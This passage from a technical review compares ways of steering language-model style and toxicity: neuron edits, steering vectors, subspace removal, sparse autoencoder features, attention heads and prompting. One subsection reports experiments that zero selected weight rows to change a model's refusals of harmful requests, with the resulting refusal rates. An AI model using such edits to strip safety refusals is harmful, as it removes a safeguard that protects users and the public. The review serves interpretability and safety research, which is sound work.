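CANS includes a similar test for safety. Wu and colleagues collected Qwen3-4B's own refusals of one set of harmful requests and marked the refusal phrases by simple text matching, without using a language model. They then tested the edited model on HarmBench, a separate benchmark of harmful requests. The share of successful attacks fell from 15.50% to 1.75%, and average ability fell by 1.11 points. Crude labels can evidently be enough when the wanted behaviour has a few standard phrases, as refusals do. Politeness or a literary style would be harder to mark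 this way.

For hallucination, by contrast, the correct answers that guided the edit came from TruthfulQA, which was also used for the test. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's hallucination rate fell from 17.75% to 0.75%, but this is weak evidence that the edit would work on other kinds of questions.

### Choosing neurons without labelled examples

Shone and Dunlap come closest to using no task data. They choose feed-forward neurons in open-weight models from three sources:

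- the passages on which a neuron is most active
- automated descriptions of the neuron
- a "J-lens" readout, which translates a vector inside the model into words that the model is disposed to produce

Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search makes the choice. The user describes the behaviour in words, so they don't have to collect examples of it. The approach relies on single neurons having a readable meaning. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), by the same authors, defends this assumption.

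Steering with the chosen neuron's output vector worked about as well as trained methods. The same approach was less successful at detecting harmful text, where the neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A plausible reason is that a detector has to recognise every variety of harmful text and needs a well-placed threshold, and labelled examples help with both. Steering may need only a push in roughly the right direction.

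Adding an output vector makes a fixed change, while the effect of deactivating a neuron depends on how active it is. In the toy layer of the first section, neuron 1 had an activation of 1.762 and an output vector that raised the score of "kid". Subtracting 1.762 times that vector has the same effect there as deactivating the neuron. But if the neuron's activation is only 0.1 in the next sentence, deactivation lowers the score of "kid" by 0.1, while the fixed subtraction still lowers it by 1.762. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on, but using the vector alone applies it regardless of context. A strong push could therefore affect sentences in which the neuron would have done nothing, so the text may be less fluent than that of trained methods even if the behaviour matches.

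Geva and colleagues also selected neurons by reading the words that output vectors promote. Their edit raised perplexity. Vectors picked by hand worked much better than automatically rated ones, so the results depend on how well the words are judged. A capable language model can now judge them, but its judgments of what is toxic or formal depend on training data that the user never sees.

Methods that start from a few words may not work for styles that depend on more than particular words. *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space* (Makwana, 2026) uses the J-lens in reverse, rather than neurons, to turn a few words for a concept into a steering vector. In a small test on Qwen3-1.7B, run on a laptop, this worked well for writing in capitals or speaking in a weird manner. For complex behaviours that a few words can't represent, the vectors were brittle and prone to hallucination. One small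 model is weak evidence, but any method that starts from words would naturally have this limit, because no short list of words identifies a polite refusal in the way that "thee" and "thou" identify Shakespearean English fairly well.

### Detoxification by searching at generation time

A method can also avoid labelled examples by searching for a less toxic continuation once the model has a prompt. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) describes one such method, TIDE, which adjusts the prompt's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens at the model's input. TIDE edits no neurons and uses no direction prepared in advance.

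Let $X$ be the embeddings and $\Phi(X)$ the toxicity score of the model's continuation. TIDE adds random noise $U_i$ to the embeddings several times, generates a continuation each time and has a toxicity scorer rate it. The changes in the score give an estimate of the gradient:

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Phi(X+\mu U_i)-\Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i$$

Here $\mu$ sets the size of the noise. Suppose the embeddings have only two numbers, $\mu$ is 0.1 and the original continuation scores 0.80. Noise in the direction (1, 0) lowers the score to 0.70, and noise in the direction (0, 1) raises it to 0.85. The estimate is then $(-0.5, 0.25)$. TIDE moves the embeddings in the opposite direction to this estimate, increasing the first number and decreasing the second. It usually takes at most three steps, and it stops once the score is below 0.5. A limit on the angle between the new and original embeddings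 keeps the prompt from changing too much.

Saglam and Kalogerias tested TIDE on four models, including Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, and report that in most settings it had the best balance between toxicity and text quality. They generated text at a low temperature, which makes the model's choices nearly deterministic. Otherwise, two continuations could differ in toxicity by chance rather than because of the noise.

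"Without training or learning anything" applies only to the user's side of the work. TIDE needs a toxicity scorer, and the example Saglam and Kalogerias give, Perspective API, is a learned classifier. In their comparison of detoxification methods, they mark many of the other methods as needing a learned component such as a classifier, but mark TIDE as needing none. They also measure the results with Perspective, so, as with CANS, they would not count any hostile text that the scorer misses.

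TIDE also has to call its scorer for every new prompt, whereas AURA uses its 2,500 comments once and adds no computation during generation. If TIDE used ten noisy copies per step, three steps would require more than 30 extra continuations for a single prompt, each with a call to the scorer.

### Fluency and meaning without task data

There is some evidence that neuron edits can work on open-ended text without human-labelled examples of the task. The best example is CANS, although it still relied on a trained classifier. Wu and colleagues also didn't measure how coherent the continuations from CANS were.

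The experiments that test whether rewriting preserves meaning used task data. The most encouraging result, that NAM-TST left content scores on Qwen nearly unchanged, therefore applies to users who have 500 suitable pairs. It doesn't extend to neurons chosen from descriptions, because an output vector that makes text more formal may also change what a sentence claims.

Researchers could test this directly with fairly little work. They could choose formality neurons from descriptions alone, edit them while Qwen rewrites Kong and colleagues' 500 informal test sentences, and ask people to compare the results with NAM-TST's for style, fluency and meaning. Repeating the test on a style that has no dataset, such as one company's way of writing to customers, would show whether the approach works where labelled text is hardest to get.

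## Whether the selected neurons cause the style

Researchers can use labelled text, a classifier or a written description to find neurons that seem to be associated with a style, but none of these methods shows that the neurons produce the style. Calling a neuron "informal" involves three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron is more active on one style | Activations on new texts in both styles with the same content | A difference in topic or length |
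| Editing the neuron changes the style | Style scores after the edit, compared with an equal edit to random neurons in the same layers | A change that any damage to those layers would cause |
| The edit does little else | Meaning, fluency and unrelated abilities, at the strength that changes the style | Good results from a weaker edit |

The random neurons should come from the same layers because the effect of an edit depends on which layer it changes. Lai and colleagues' style neurons are mostly in the last few of LLaMA-3's 32 layers. If they drew random neurons from the whole network, only an eighth would fall in the last four layers.

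The control neurons should also have activations similar in size to those of the selected neurons. Lai and colleagues select for high activations, and zeroing a neuron with an activation of 3 removes 30 times as much of its output vector as zeroing one with an activation of 0.1. The neurons they discard as overlap would be a reasonable control because these are strongly active on both styles.

A control can also show that an edit works better than it seems. Deactivating source-style neurons raised informal-to-formal accuracy by only half a point. If deactivating matched random neurons lowered it by five points, the choice of neurons would account for a difference of five and a half points. Lai and colleagues' four-way test didn't include random neurons. Tang and colleagues tested them for languages, and Suau and colleagues for toxicity. In both cases, the selected neurons had a much larger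 effect than the random ones.

### Responding to a style without producing it

Most of the selection rules for languages, styles and toxicity use only a neuron's activations and ignore its output vector. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 on informal text and 0.2 on formal text, but its output vector lowers the score of "kid" by 0.5 per unit of activation. Every rule that compares activations would label it informal. Deactivating it on informal text would multiply the weight of "kid" by $\exp(2.0 \times 0.5)$, or about 2.7, and make the output more informal. A model could well use such neurons when it rewrites an informal sentence as a formal one.

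*Atomic Literary Styling* (October 2025) reports a result of this kind. Enkhbayar ranked neurons in GPT-2 Medium by how well their activations separated Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* from imitations by GPT-4, then set the top neurons in layer 21 to zero while the model continued passages from the story.

| Neurons set to zero | Change in style score |
|---|---|
| 1 | −13.4% |
| 2 | about 0 |
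| 5 | −8.0% |
| 10 | +10.8% |
| 20 | +14.0% |
| 50 | +25.7% |

Deactivating 50 neurons raised the score from 0.793 to 0.997. A separate test deactivated ten neurons one at a time. The score fell for four of them but improved by 8.8% on average across all ten. Enkhbayar concludes that neurons that respond to literary text may interfere with writing it.

The improvement was not consistent. When Enkhbayar deactivated neurons in one, two, three and four layers, the score fell every time, by between 1.8% and 20.7%. Deactivating a single neuron lowered it by 32.6%, a larger change than deactivating any group produced. These results look more like noise than a pattern. The score combines only short words, sentence length and commas, and the main steering tests used three prompts with 250 sampled tokens each. If the ablations used the same amount of text and the reported comma density is per 100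 words, each condition had fewer than 30 commas, and chance alone would change that count by about a fifth.

The steering results also conflict with the explanation. Multiplying the activations of literary neurons by 2.5 produced more short words, longer sentences and more commas, which are the changes the score appears to reward. If both strengthening and removing these neurons make text more literary, the score may just respond to any disturbance of the model. Enkhbayar reports no control experiment with randomly chosen neurons, which would have tested this directly.

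The paper doesn't make clear which neurons were involved. The text gives a maximum effect size of 1.4, in layer 18, but a table gives 3.12, in layer 21. The neuron whose removal did the most harm isn't among the 20 strongest in the table, although the single-neuron test supposedly used the top ten. One of the unedited model's continuations follows Melville's opening almost word for word, so many of the neurons may detect familiar text rather than literary style.

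The arithmetic with "kid" shows that the warning about correlation is correct, but this experiment is poor evidence that literary neurons usually work against literary writing.

### Selecting by effect

Attribution methods estimate how much each neuron affects a chosen output. Let $m$ be the model's score for one word minus its score for another, for example "child" minus "kid". If a neuron's activation is $a_i$ on one text and $a_i'$ on a contrasting text, a simple attribution score is

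$$A_i = (a_i - a_i')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}$$

Attribution gives a score of 0.1 to a neuron whose activation differs by 2.0 but whose gradient is 0.05. It gives 0.5 to a neuron whose activation differs by only 0.5 but whose gradient is 1.0. Attribution therefore ranks the second neuron higher, while a comparison of activations alone would rank the first higher. NAM-TST's index also includes a gradient, but not the gradient of the output.

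Arora and colleagues used a refined version of this score to find the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject. They judged a set of neurons $C$ by two tests, both of which replace activations with their averages:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{only } C \text{ intact}) - m_0}{m_{\text{full}} - m_0}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\text{all but } C \text{ intact}) - m_0}{m_{\text{full}} - m_0}$$

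Here $m_{\text{full}}$ is the score of the unedited model and $m_0$ is the score when every neuron is replaced. Ideally, faithfulness is 1, which means the selected neurons are sufficient, and completeness is 0, which means nothing else can serve the same function. With about 200 neurons selected, both measures were close to these values.

For style, a set of neurons could easily have good faithfulness but poor completeness. Suppose $m_{\text{full}}$ is 4 and $m_0$ is 0. If a set of formality neurons preserves a score of 3.6 by itself, its faithfulness is 0.9. If the score is still 2.8 without them, completeness is 0.7, so the rest of the network can produce most of the formality too. Verb agreement is a choice between two forms of one word, but a style affects many words at once, so there is no reason to expect 200 neurons to be enough.

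### An audit of the selection rules

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) compared seven ways of ranking neurons by editing the neurons each one selected. It defines a neuron as one row of any weight matrix in the model's blocks, so attention rows count as neurons, and a feed-forward neuron's gate and "up" parts count separately. Zeroing either part sets the whole feed-forward neuron's activation to zero, so much of the edit is deactivation in the usual sense.

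They first zeroed the 30% of rows that each method rated least important to Llama-3.1-8B. If a ranking is good, the model should remain mostly usable. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 98 with integrated gradients and 830 with layer-wise relevance propagation, which are both attribution methods. It was about 140,000 with average activation, so that method had ranked essential rows among the least important.

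The activation ranking was nevertheless extremely stable. Rankings from 8 and from 128 text samples had a correlation of 0.994, compared with 0.913 for relevance propagation. A method can therefore find the same wrong neurons every time, and Kong and colleagues' check on how many pairs they needed can't rule this out.

A second experiment tested whether the methods could find rows that control refusal of harmful requests. Eswar and colleagues used matched harmful and harmless prompts to find rows that favoured openings such as "Sure" over ones such as "Unfortunately", specifically on harmful prompts. They zeroed those rows and, as a control, separately zeroed the same number of random rows in each layer. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B refused, with relevance propagation as the selection method.

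| Kind of request | Selected rows zeroed | Random rows, same layers |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Adult content | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 56.0% | 0.5% |

Zeroing rows with high average activation reduced refusals of hateful requests from 48.8% to 12.4%, the opposite of the intended effect. This is strong evidence that the particular rows matter, not just the layers.

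That failure doesn't transfer directly to style neurons, because the attribution methods used the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts, while the activation method ranked rows only by overall size. The activation method is a poor stand-in for Suau and colleagues' AUROC, which compares two classes of text. It is closer to Lai and colleagues' rule, which keeps the highest activations before any comparison. A fair test for style would give both kinds of method the same pairs of formal and informal sentences.

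The two attribution methods also chose very different rows: of all the rows in either method's top 1%, only 3% to 6% appeared in both. Both methods still produced refusals, which means that many different sets of rows must be sufficient. Eswar and colleagues don't claim that their rows are necessary. Two studies of formality could likewise find almost entirely different neurons and both be right that editing them changes the style, but that would not justify calling either set the mechanism of formality.

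The edits were less successful at preserving other behavior. For hate and crime, the model refused at most 8% of the matched harmless prompts, but its refusal rate on a harder set of harmless prompts rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 22 to 34 percentage points. For medical and legal requests, the edit had to zero so many rows that the model lost nearly all its ability to solve the mathematics problems. The rows plainly affected refusal, but many of them must also have contributed to other tasks.

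### How much of detoxification runs through toxic neurons

Editing neurons can show which ones are able to reduce toxicity, but another method of reducing it may hardly use those neurons. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues examined this for the fine-tuning method DPO. They trained four models with DPO to prefer non-toxic continuations over toxic ones, then looked for the neurons responsible for the change.

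Yang and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to each model's final running state, which gave a direction $t$ for toxicity. A neuron with activation $a_i$ and output vector $v_i$ contributes $a_i\,(v_i \cdot t)$ along this direction. The 256 neurons whose output vectors best matched $t$ were the "toxic neurons". Without changing the original model's weights, they set these neurons to their average activations after DPO and measured the drop in toxicity. They repeated the test with larger groups of neurons. The figures below are percentages of the drop that DPO achieved, calculated from the published toxicity scores.

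| Neurons changed | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 most toxic | 24% | 3% | 2% | 16% |
| All active toxic neurons whose contribution fell | 41% | 3% | 7% | 2% |
| All neurons whose contribution fell | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

The last row covers just over half of the feed-forward neurons in each model. It includes neurons that point away from toxicity and became more active, and neurons with a toxic output vector but a negative activation. If one of the latter goes from −0.2 to −0.3, it suppresses toxic words more strongly, whereas setting it to zero would remove that suppression. Selecting neurons by high positive activations on toxic text would miss both kinds.

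The totals can exceed 100% because Yang and colleagues changed only the neurons that had moved in the helpful direction, whose effect the other neurons had partly cancelled under DPO.

The analysis explains only how DPO reduces toxicity. DPO penalises large departures from the original model, which may be why it spreads small changes across so many neurons. Changing a few neurons can still be enough to reduce toxicity, as Geva and colleagues showed by editing ten output vectors, even if fine-tuning mostly uses others. But the DPO result undermines the idea that a short list of toxic neurons contains everything that makes a model toxic. Silencing those neurons may leave the model many other ways to produce the same words.

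### Do neurons mix unrelated concepts?

The side effects of an edit depend partly on whether each neuron has a single function. In the older view, most neurons have several. Anthropic (2023) called the neuron the most natural computational unit of a network but not a natural unit for human understanding, because so many neurons respond to unrelated inputs. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features nearly perpendicular directions. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out that neurons could also respond to unrelated inputs for other reasons.

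The opposing case grew quickly in late 2026. In October, Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. In this account, much of the apparent mixing comes from neurons that gradually take on neighbouring meanings. For example, one neuron began by detecting the letters "iy" and came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

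Counting poles separately overstates how cleanly neurons can be edited, because deactivating a neuron removes both its positive and negative poles. If 90% of poles have one main function and a neuron's two poles are independent, each pole has one main function in only 81% of neurons. Even in those neurons, the two poles may have different functions.

Tigges, Cammarata and colleagues supplied more systematic evidence from a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many feed-forward networks. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen networks raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, when the alternative was random text. They concede that some neurons really are polysemantic. Neurons had most of their influence at extreme activations, roughly the top and bottom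 3%. A style rule that averages over every token mixes these extreme activations with many weak ones that matter much less and are harder to describe.

Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the running state instead of what makes them fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" in two unrelated contexts, for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron fires doesn't include "John", which is another reason not to select neurons only by their activity.

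A neuron that does only one thing at a time can still do different things in different contexts, and a permanent edit affects all of them. Deactivating the "John" neuron, for example, would affect both the software question and the Gospel question. If the 1% rate held for style neurons, deactivating 1,000 of them would also remove up to about ten mixed contributions at a typical token.

### The reply about scale

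inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objected that the sparsity figures came from a single model. The reply tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep at every token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the necessary share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 neurons to about 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary, non-expert models.

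The sparsity also depends partly on which neurons are counted. The model that Tigges and colleagues tested has one expert network that is always on, which they left untouched. inneratom-ai found that counting this network raises the share of active neurons their rule keeps from 7.8% to about 18%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the way the model sorts tokens between experts. The reply did not include the same test on Tigges and colleagues' model.

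This doesn't refute the claim that most neurons have one main job. Whether a model needs 286,000 neurons at each token or very few, each neuron could have one role or several. inneratom-ai planned a separate labelling study to test Cammarata's 90% figure.

The choice of text is another source of disagreement. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, responded to the same claims by noting that interpretability is supposed to predict behaviour in unexpected situations. A neuron that seems to have a single role in ordinary web text might have another in the insults or Elizabethan verse that a style edit has to handle.

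### What the dispute means for side effects

If the older view is right, deactivating a neuron for informal style can damage an apparently unrelated ability, such as arithmetic or French. Researchers would have to test every edit on a wide range of tasks, and might do better with sparse autoencoder features. If the newer view is right, most side effects should involve related material. Deactivating a neuron for swear words might also make the model worse at quoting people accurately or warning about offensive language, but researchers could predict this from a description of the neuron.

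The location of the edit also matters. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that models compress extra features into the running state but not into feed-forward neurons, because compression everywhere would create too much interference. If that is right, shifting coordinates of the running state, as NAM-TST does, should have more unrelated side effects than editing feed-forward neurons.

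Sparsity does little to keep style edits from damaging a model, because Lai and colleagues remove some of the strongest activations, which a model needs most, whereas Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest. If the reply about scale is right, editing a fixed number of neurons will also affect a smaller part of what a larger model uses, so the edit may do less damage but also change the style less.

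Even a neuron with a single effect can combine style with meaning. Neuron 1 in the toy layer only raises the score of "kid", which is informal and also refers to a child, so deactivating the neuron removes support for both the style and the meaning.

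## Neuron edits compared with other ways of steering

Editing neurons is one of several ways to make a model's text politer or less toxic. Other methods add a direction to the model's hidden state, remove several directions from it, edit sparse autoencoder features or attention heads, or ask for the style in a prompt. For all the methods that edit the model's internals, including neuron edits, a stronger edit produces more of the wanted style but usually reduces fluency or loses some of the meaning.

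### Adding a direction to the running state

To build a steering vector, researchers run texts with and without the wanted property through a model, average the running state over each set at some layer, and subtract one average from the other. During generation they add the result, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$:

$$r = \bar x_{\text{target}} - \bar x_{\text{source}}, \qquad x \leftarrow x + \alpha r$$

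Konen and colleagues applied this idea to writing style in 2024. The method needs no training and doesn't require choosing individual neurons. But the vector also captures any other difference between the two sets of texts, such as topic.

A better steering vector can reduce the loss of fluency. Wang and colleagues made answers to general questions more formal and had GPT-4.1 rate them from 1 to 10. A vector computed as a plain average difference scored 6.83 for formality and 6.25 for fluency, while their own vector, Causal-Steer, scored 8.61 and 8.66. When they made answers more informal, the two vectors scored nearly the same for style, and the plain vector's answers were slightly more fluent (8.08 against 7.73).

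A push at one layer may also leave part of the difference in place at the next. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* therefore borrows a formula from control engineering. At layer $k$ it adds

$$u(k) = K_p\, r(k) + K_i \sum_{j<k} r(j) + K_d\,\big(r(k) - r(k-1)\big)$$

Here $r(k)$ is the average difference that remains at layer $k$ after the earlier corrections. The sum strengthens the correction if the difference persists from layer to layer, and the last term weakens it if the difference is shrinking. Suppose the differences at three successive layers are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.7, and the constants are 1, 0.1 and 0.05. The correction at the third layer is 0.7 + 0.18 − 0.005 = 0.875, instead of 0.7. The method computes these vectors in advance from training examples, so they don't change with the text the model is writing.

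The paper also compares AURA with direction methods on 1,000 prompts, using an instruction-tuned Llama-3 8B to judge toxicity. The toxicity rate of the base Llama-3 8B fell from 15.0% to 8.1% with AURA, 6.7% with a plain steering vector and 4.4% with the feedback formula. On Gemma-2 2B, it fell from 13.4% to 9.0%, 5.4% and 2.9%, respectively. AURA preserved knowledge better, with MMLU accuracy staying within 0.2 points of the unedited models', while the two direction methods lost between 0.8 and 1.8 points.

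AURA was at some disadvantage because it has no strength setting to tune. The comparison could not include CANS, which did not yet exist. The paper also overstates its method's lead. It reports a roughly eightfold reduction under both the RoBERTa classifier and the judge, but by the judge's figures the reduction is only 4.6-fold on Gemma and 3.4-fold on Llama.

### Comparing methods at equal topicality

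Any method with a strength setting can produce the least toxic text in a comparison if its users raise the setting far enough. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) therefore compares methods at equal topicality, the similarity between a prompt and its continuation.

Their own method trains an encoder $e$, which compresses the final running state $h$ into a form that should contain no information about toxicity, and a decoder $d$, which rebuilds the state from that form and a label. During generation they add the difference between the decoder's two versions of the state:

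$$h \leftarrow h + \beta\,\big[d(e(h), \text{non-toxic}) - d(e(h), \text{toxic})\big]$$

This shift depends on $h$, so it varies with the text. On Qwen2.5-7B, unedited continuations had a toxicity score of 0.163, a perplexity of 3.44 and a topicality of 0.387. At a topicality of about 0.30, a fixed vector lowered toxicity to 0.047 with a perplexity of 4.98, and the new method lowered it to 0.037 with a perplexity of 4.77. At a topicality of about 0.26, the fixed vector lowered toxicity to 0.029 with a perplexity of 6.60, and the new method lowered it to 0.018 with a perplexity of 6.86.

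The new method is more complex than the fixed vector and improves on it modestly, but both make the text less fluent and less relevant to the prompt. Without the matching, a reader could compare the fixed vector at its strongest (0.029) with the new method at its weakest (0.074) and conclude that the fixed vector is better. Simai and colleagues did not include a neuron method.

### Removing a toxic subspace

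Two papers by one group argue that editing individual feed-forward neurons misses much of a model's toxicity. *GloSS over Toxicity* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2025) ranked the output vectors of GPT-2 Medium by how closely they matched a toxicity direction. Suppressing the top ones lowered the toxicity score by less than 0.08, and suppressing more sometimes raised it again. *Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on a small Qwen3 model, where removing the top 500 lowered the score by only 0.04.

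Their explanation is that the remaining neurons can still combine to produce toxic text. For example, suppose the first coordinate of the running state represents toxicity and three neurons are active.

| Neuron | Output vector | Activation | Added to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.9, 0.1) | 1 | (0.9, 0.1) |
| 2 | (0.2, 1.0) | 4 | (0.8, 4.0) |
| 3 | (−0.3, 0.5) | −2 | (0.6, −1.0) |

Only neuron 1 looks toxic, but it supplies just 0.9 of the total of 2.3, so deactivating it leaves 1.4. Setting the first coordinate of all three output vectors to zero removes the whole 2.3 and leaves the second coordinate unchanged at 3.1.

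GLOSS, the method in both papers, applies this remedy to several directions at once. The 2026 version compares feed-forward outputs on 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences and finds the main directions in which they differ in each layer. It keeps the directions that most strongly promote words on a list of bad words and combines them into one subspace for the whole model. If $P$ projects a vector onto that subspace, GLOSS replaces each layer's output matrix $W$ with $(I-P)W$, which leaves every neuron active but removes the part of its output that lies in the subspace.

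On Llama 3.1 8B, this lowered toxicity from 0.427 to 0.245 and raised perplexity from 9.71 to 11.16. Removing a random subspace of the same size only lowered toxicity to 0.413 and raised perplexity to 12.57, which is good evidence that the chosen directions matter. The list of bad words biases the choice of directions towards crude language, although Duan and colleagues note that another toxicity signal could replace the list.

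The failed edit of the top 500 neurons is weaker evidence against neuron edits in general, because Duan and colleagues chose the neurons by their output vectors alone, regardless of how active they were, and 500 is only about 0.5% of GPT-2 Medium's feed-forward neurons. When Wu and colleagues uniformly halved 8,000 neurons chosen by their gradients, they removed most of the toxic continuations from Qwen3-4B.

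Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, remove a subspace from the final running state instead. They mark a word as toxic if deleting it makes the whole continuation less toxic, then calculate how the word's log-probability changes with the state. For the softmax formula in the first section, that gradient is

$$\nabla_x \log p(y) = e_y - \sum_w p(w)\, e_w$$

This is the toxic word's vector minus the average vector of the words the model expected. The resulting subspace must therefore consist largely of toxic words' vectors, although Singh and colleagues wanted to capture toxicity that depends on context. Removing the subspace removes evidence both for and against those words, so it could raise a swear word's score where the model's state pointed away from that word's vector. Average toxicity still fell by 38% on Mistral-7B.

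### Editing sparse autoencoder features

In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) ran a list of profane and derogatory terms through autoencoders trained on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 2B. They kept a few features per layer that responded strongly and had fitting descriptions. They then tried ablation, which sets a feature to zero, and steering, which subtracts a multiple of the feature's vector.

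Ablation and steering make edits of very different sizes. Suppose a feature has a maximum activation of 10 and an activation of 1 on the current token. Ablation subtracts 1 times the feature's vector. Steering at a strength of 2.5 times the maximum subtracts 25 times the vector, even on tokens where the feature is inactive.

Ablation reduced toxicity only moderately, and DPO did better on both models. Constant steering brought GPT-2's toxicity close to zero at strengths of 2 and above, but GPT-4o-mini rated nearly all the text incoherent at strengths of 1.5 and above. Gemma's toxicity fell to 0.11 while its text stayed about as fluent as before. Steering only on tokens where a toxic feature was active preserved more of GPT-2's fluency but removed less toxicity. For constant steering, Goyal and colleagues report results for the feature that detoxified best, so these results look somewhat better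 than a user could expect.

Using an autoencoder with four times as many features didn't help. It split toxicity among several narrow features, and steering with the best one left toxicity 0.062 higher on average than steering with the smaller autoencoder. Adding the narrow features' vectors together reduced that gap to 0.01.

NeuroSteer (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *From Black Box to Controller*) also uses autoencoder features, which the paper calls neurons. It selects the features that are active more often on target text than on opposite text, sets them to their average values, and converts the result into a change to the running state. This calculation doesn't depend on the text being generated, so NeuroSteer in effect adds a fixed steering vector built from features.

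In its sentiment results on GPT-2, extra strength quickly stops being worthwhile. The unedited model never continued a negative prompt positively, and its perplexity was 29.3. At a strength of 0.6, 98.4% of continuations were positive and perplexity was 33.8. Raising the strength to 2.1 increased the positive share only to 99.2%, while perplexity rose almost fourfold to 125.8. On Gemma-2 2B, the strongest reported setting raised the share from 41.0% to only 74.1%, with no rise in perplexity.

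For detoxification, Chen and colleagues compare NeuroSteer with older methods that train or adjust GPT-2 models. The table gives a selection.

| Method | Parameters | Average highest toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 117M | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.45 |
| DAPT (further training on non-toxic text) | 117M | 0.428 | 0.360 | 31.21 |
| DExperts (adjusts word scores) | 117M | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38.20 |
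| LM-Steer (trains an added layer) | 117M | 0.296 | 0.129 | 36.87 |
| LM-Steer | 762M | 0.249 | 0.089 | 28.26 |
| MuCoLa (searches for text that satisfies a classifier) | 762M | 0.308 | 0.088 | 29.92 |
| NeuroSteer | 117M | 0.069 | 0.008 | 11.56 |

NeuroSteer's lead looks too large to accept without question. A strength of 0.1 more than halved perplexity in the detoxification test but lowered it by only about two points in the sentiment test. Chen and colleagues ran their own baselines for politeness and stance but describe those for detoxification as already available, so the other methods' detoxification scores probably come from earlier papers. If those papers used a different number of continuations, the comparison would be distorted, because the highest toxicity among 25 continuations tends to be greater than among five. Chen and colleagues also warn that the model sizes differ.

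### Editing attention heads

An attention layer has several heads, each of which brings in information from earlier tokens. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that control a persona, such as a humorous, evil or sycophantic one. They collected answers to the same questions under contrasting system prompts and calculated the average difference at the input and output of every attention and feed-forward layer. In the running state, the direction of that difference changed sharply after one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B) and then stayed stable.

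Within that layer, each head's score is the dot product of its contribution with the layer's total. If three heads contribute (2, 0), (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5), the total is (3, 1) and the scores are 6, 3.5 and 0.5. The scores add up to the squared length of the total, here 10, so the first head accounts for 60%. In both models, three heads stood out for all six personas, and steering them substantially strengthened the personas.

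Izawa and colleagues report that editing these three heads reduced coherence much less than adding a vector to the whole running state. The plain-language summary on the conference page for *Steering at the Source* describes the model's writing ability as perfectly preserved, but the abstract claims only that the edit mitigates the damage.

They also found that steering the output of any one feed-forward layer barely changed the persona. Editing feed-forward neurons could still control style, because neuron methods usually edit many layers at once. The experiment also favours attention, since the persona comes from a system prompt and attention carries information from the prompt to the answer. A style learned from the wording of ordinary sentences might depend on other parts of the model.

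They found that MMLU and perplexity can miss incoherent text, which matters for evaluating every method in this section. When steering made the text incoherent, MMLU accuracy changed by no more than 0.5% for five of the six personas, and perplexity did not reliably reveal the problem. Goyal and colleagues similarly found that GPT-2 kept most of its benchmark accuracy at steering strengths that ruined its writing. AURA's stable MMLU scores are therefore poor evidence that text generated with it stays coherent.

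### Prompting

AxBench, a benchmark from 2025, tests steering on thousands of concepts described in ordinary language. According to Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, simple prompting outperformed the steering methods it tested. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept ($C$), for following the instruction ($I$) and for fluency ($F$), and the benchmark combines the three:

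$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, while one that leaves out the concept gets 0, even if it is fluent. On Gemma-2 9B, prompting scored 1.075, a plain steering vector 0.322 and autoencoder features 0.191.

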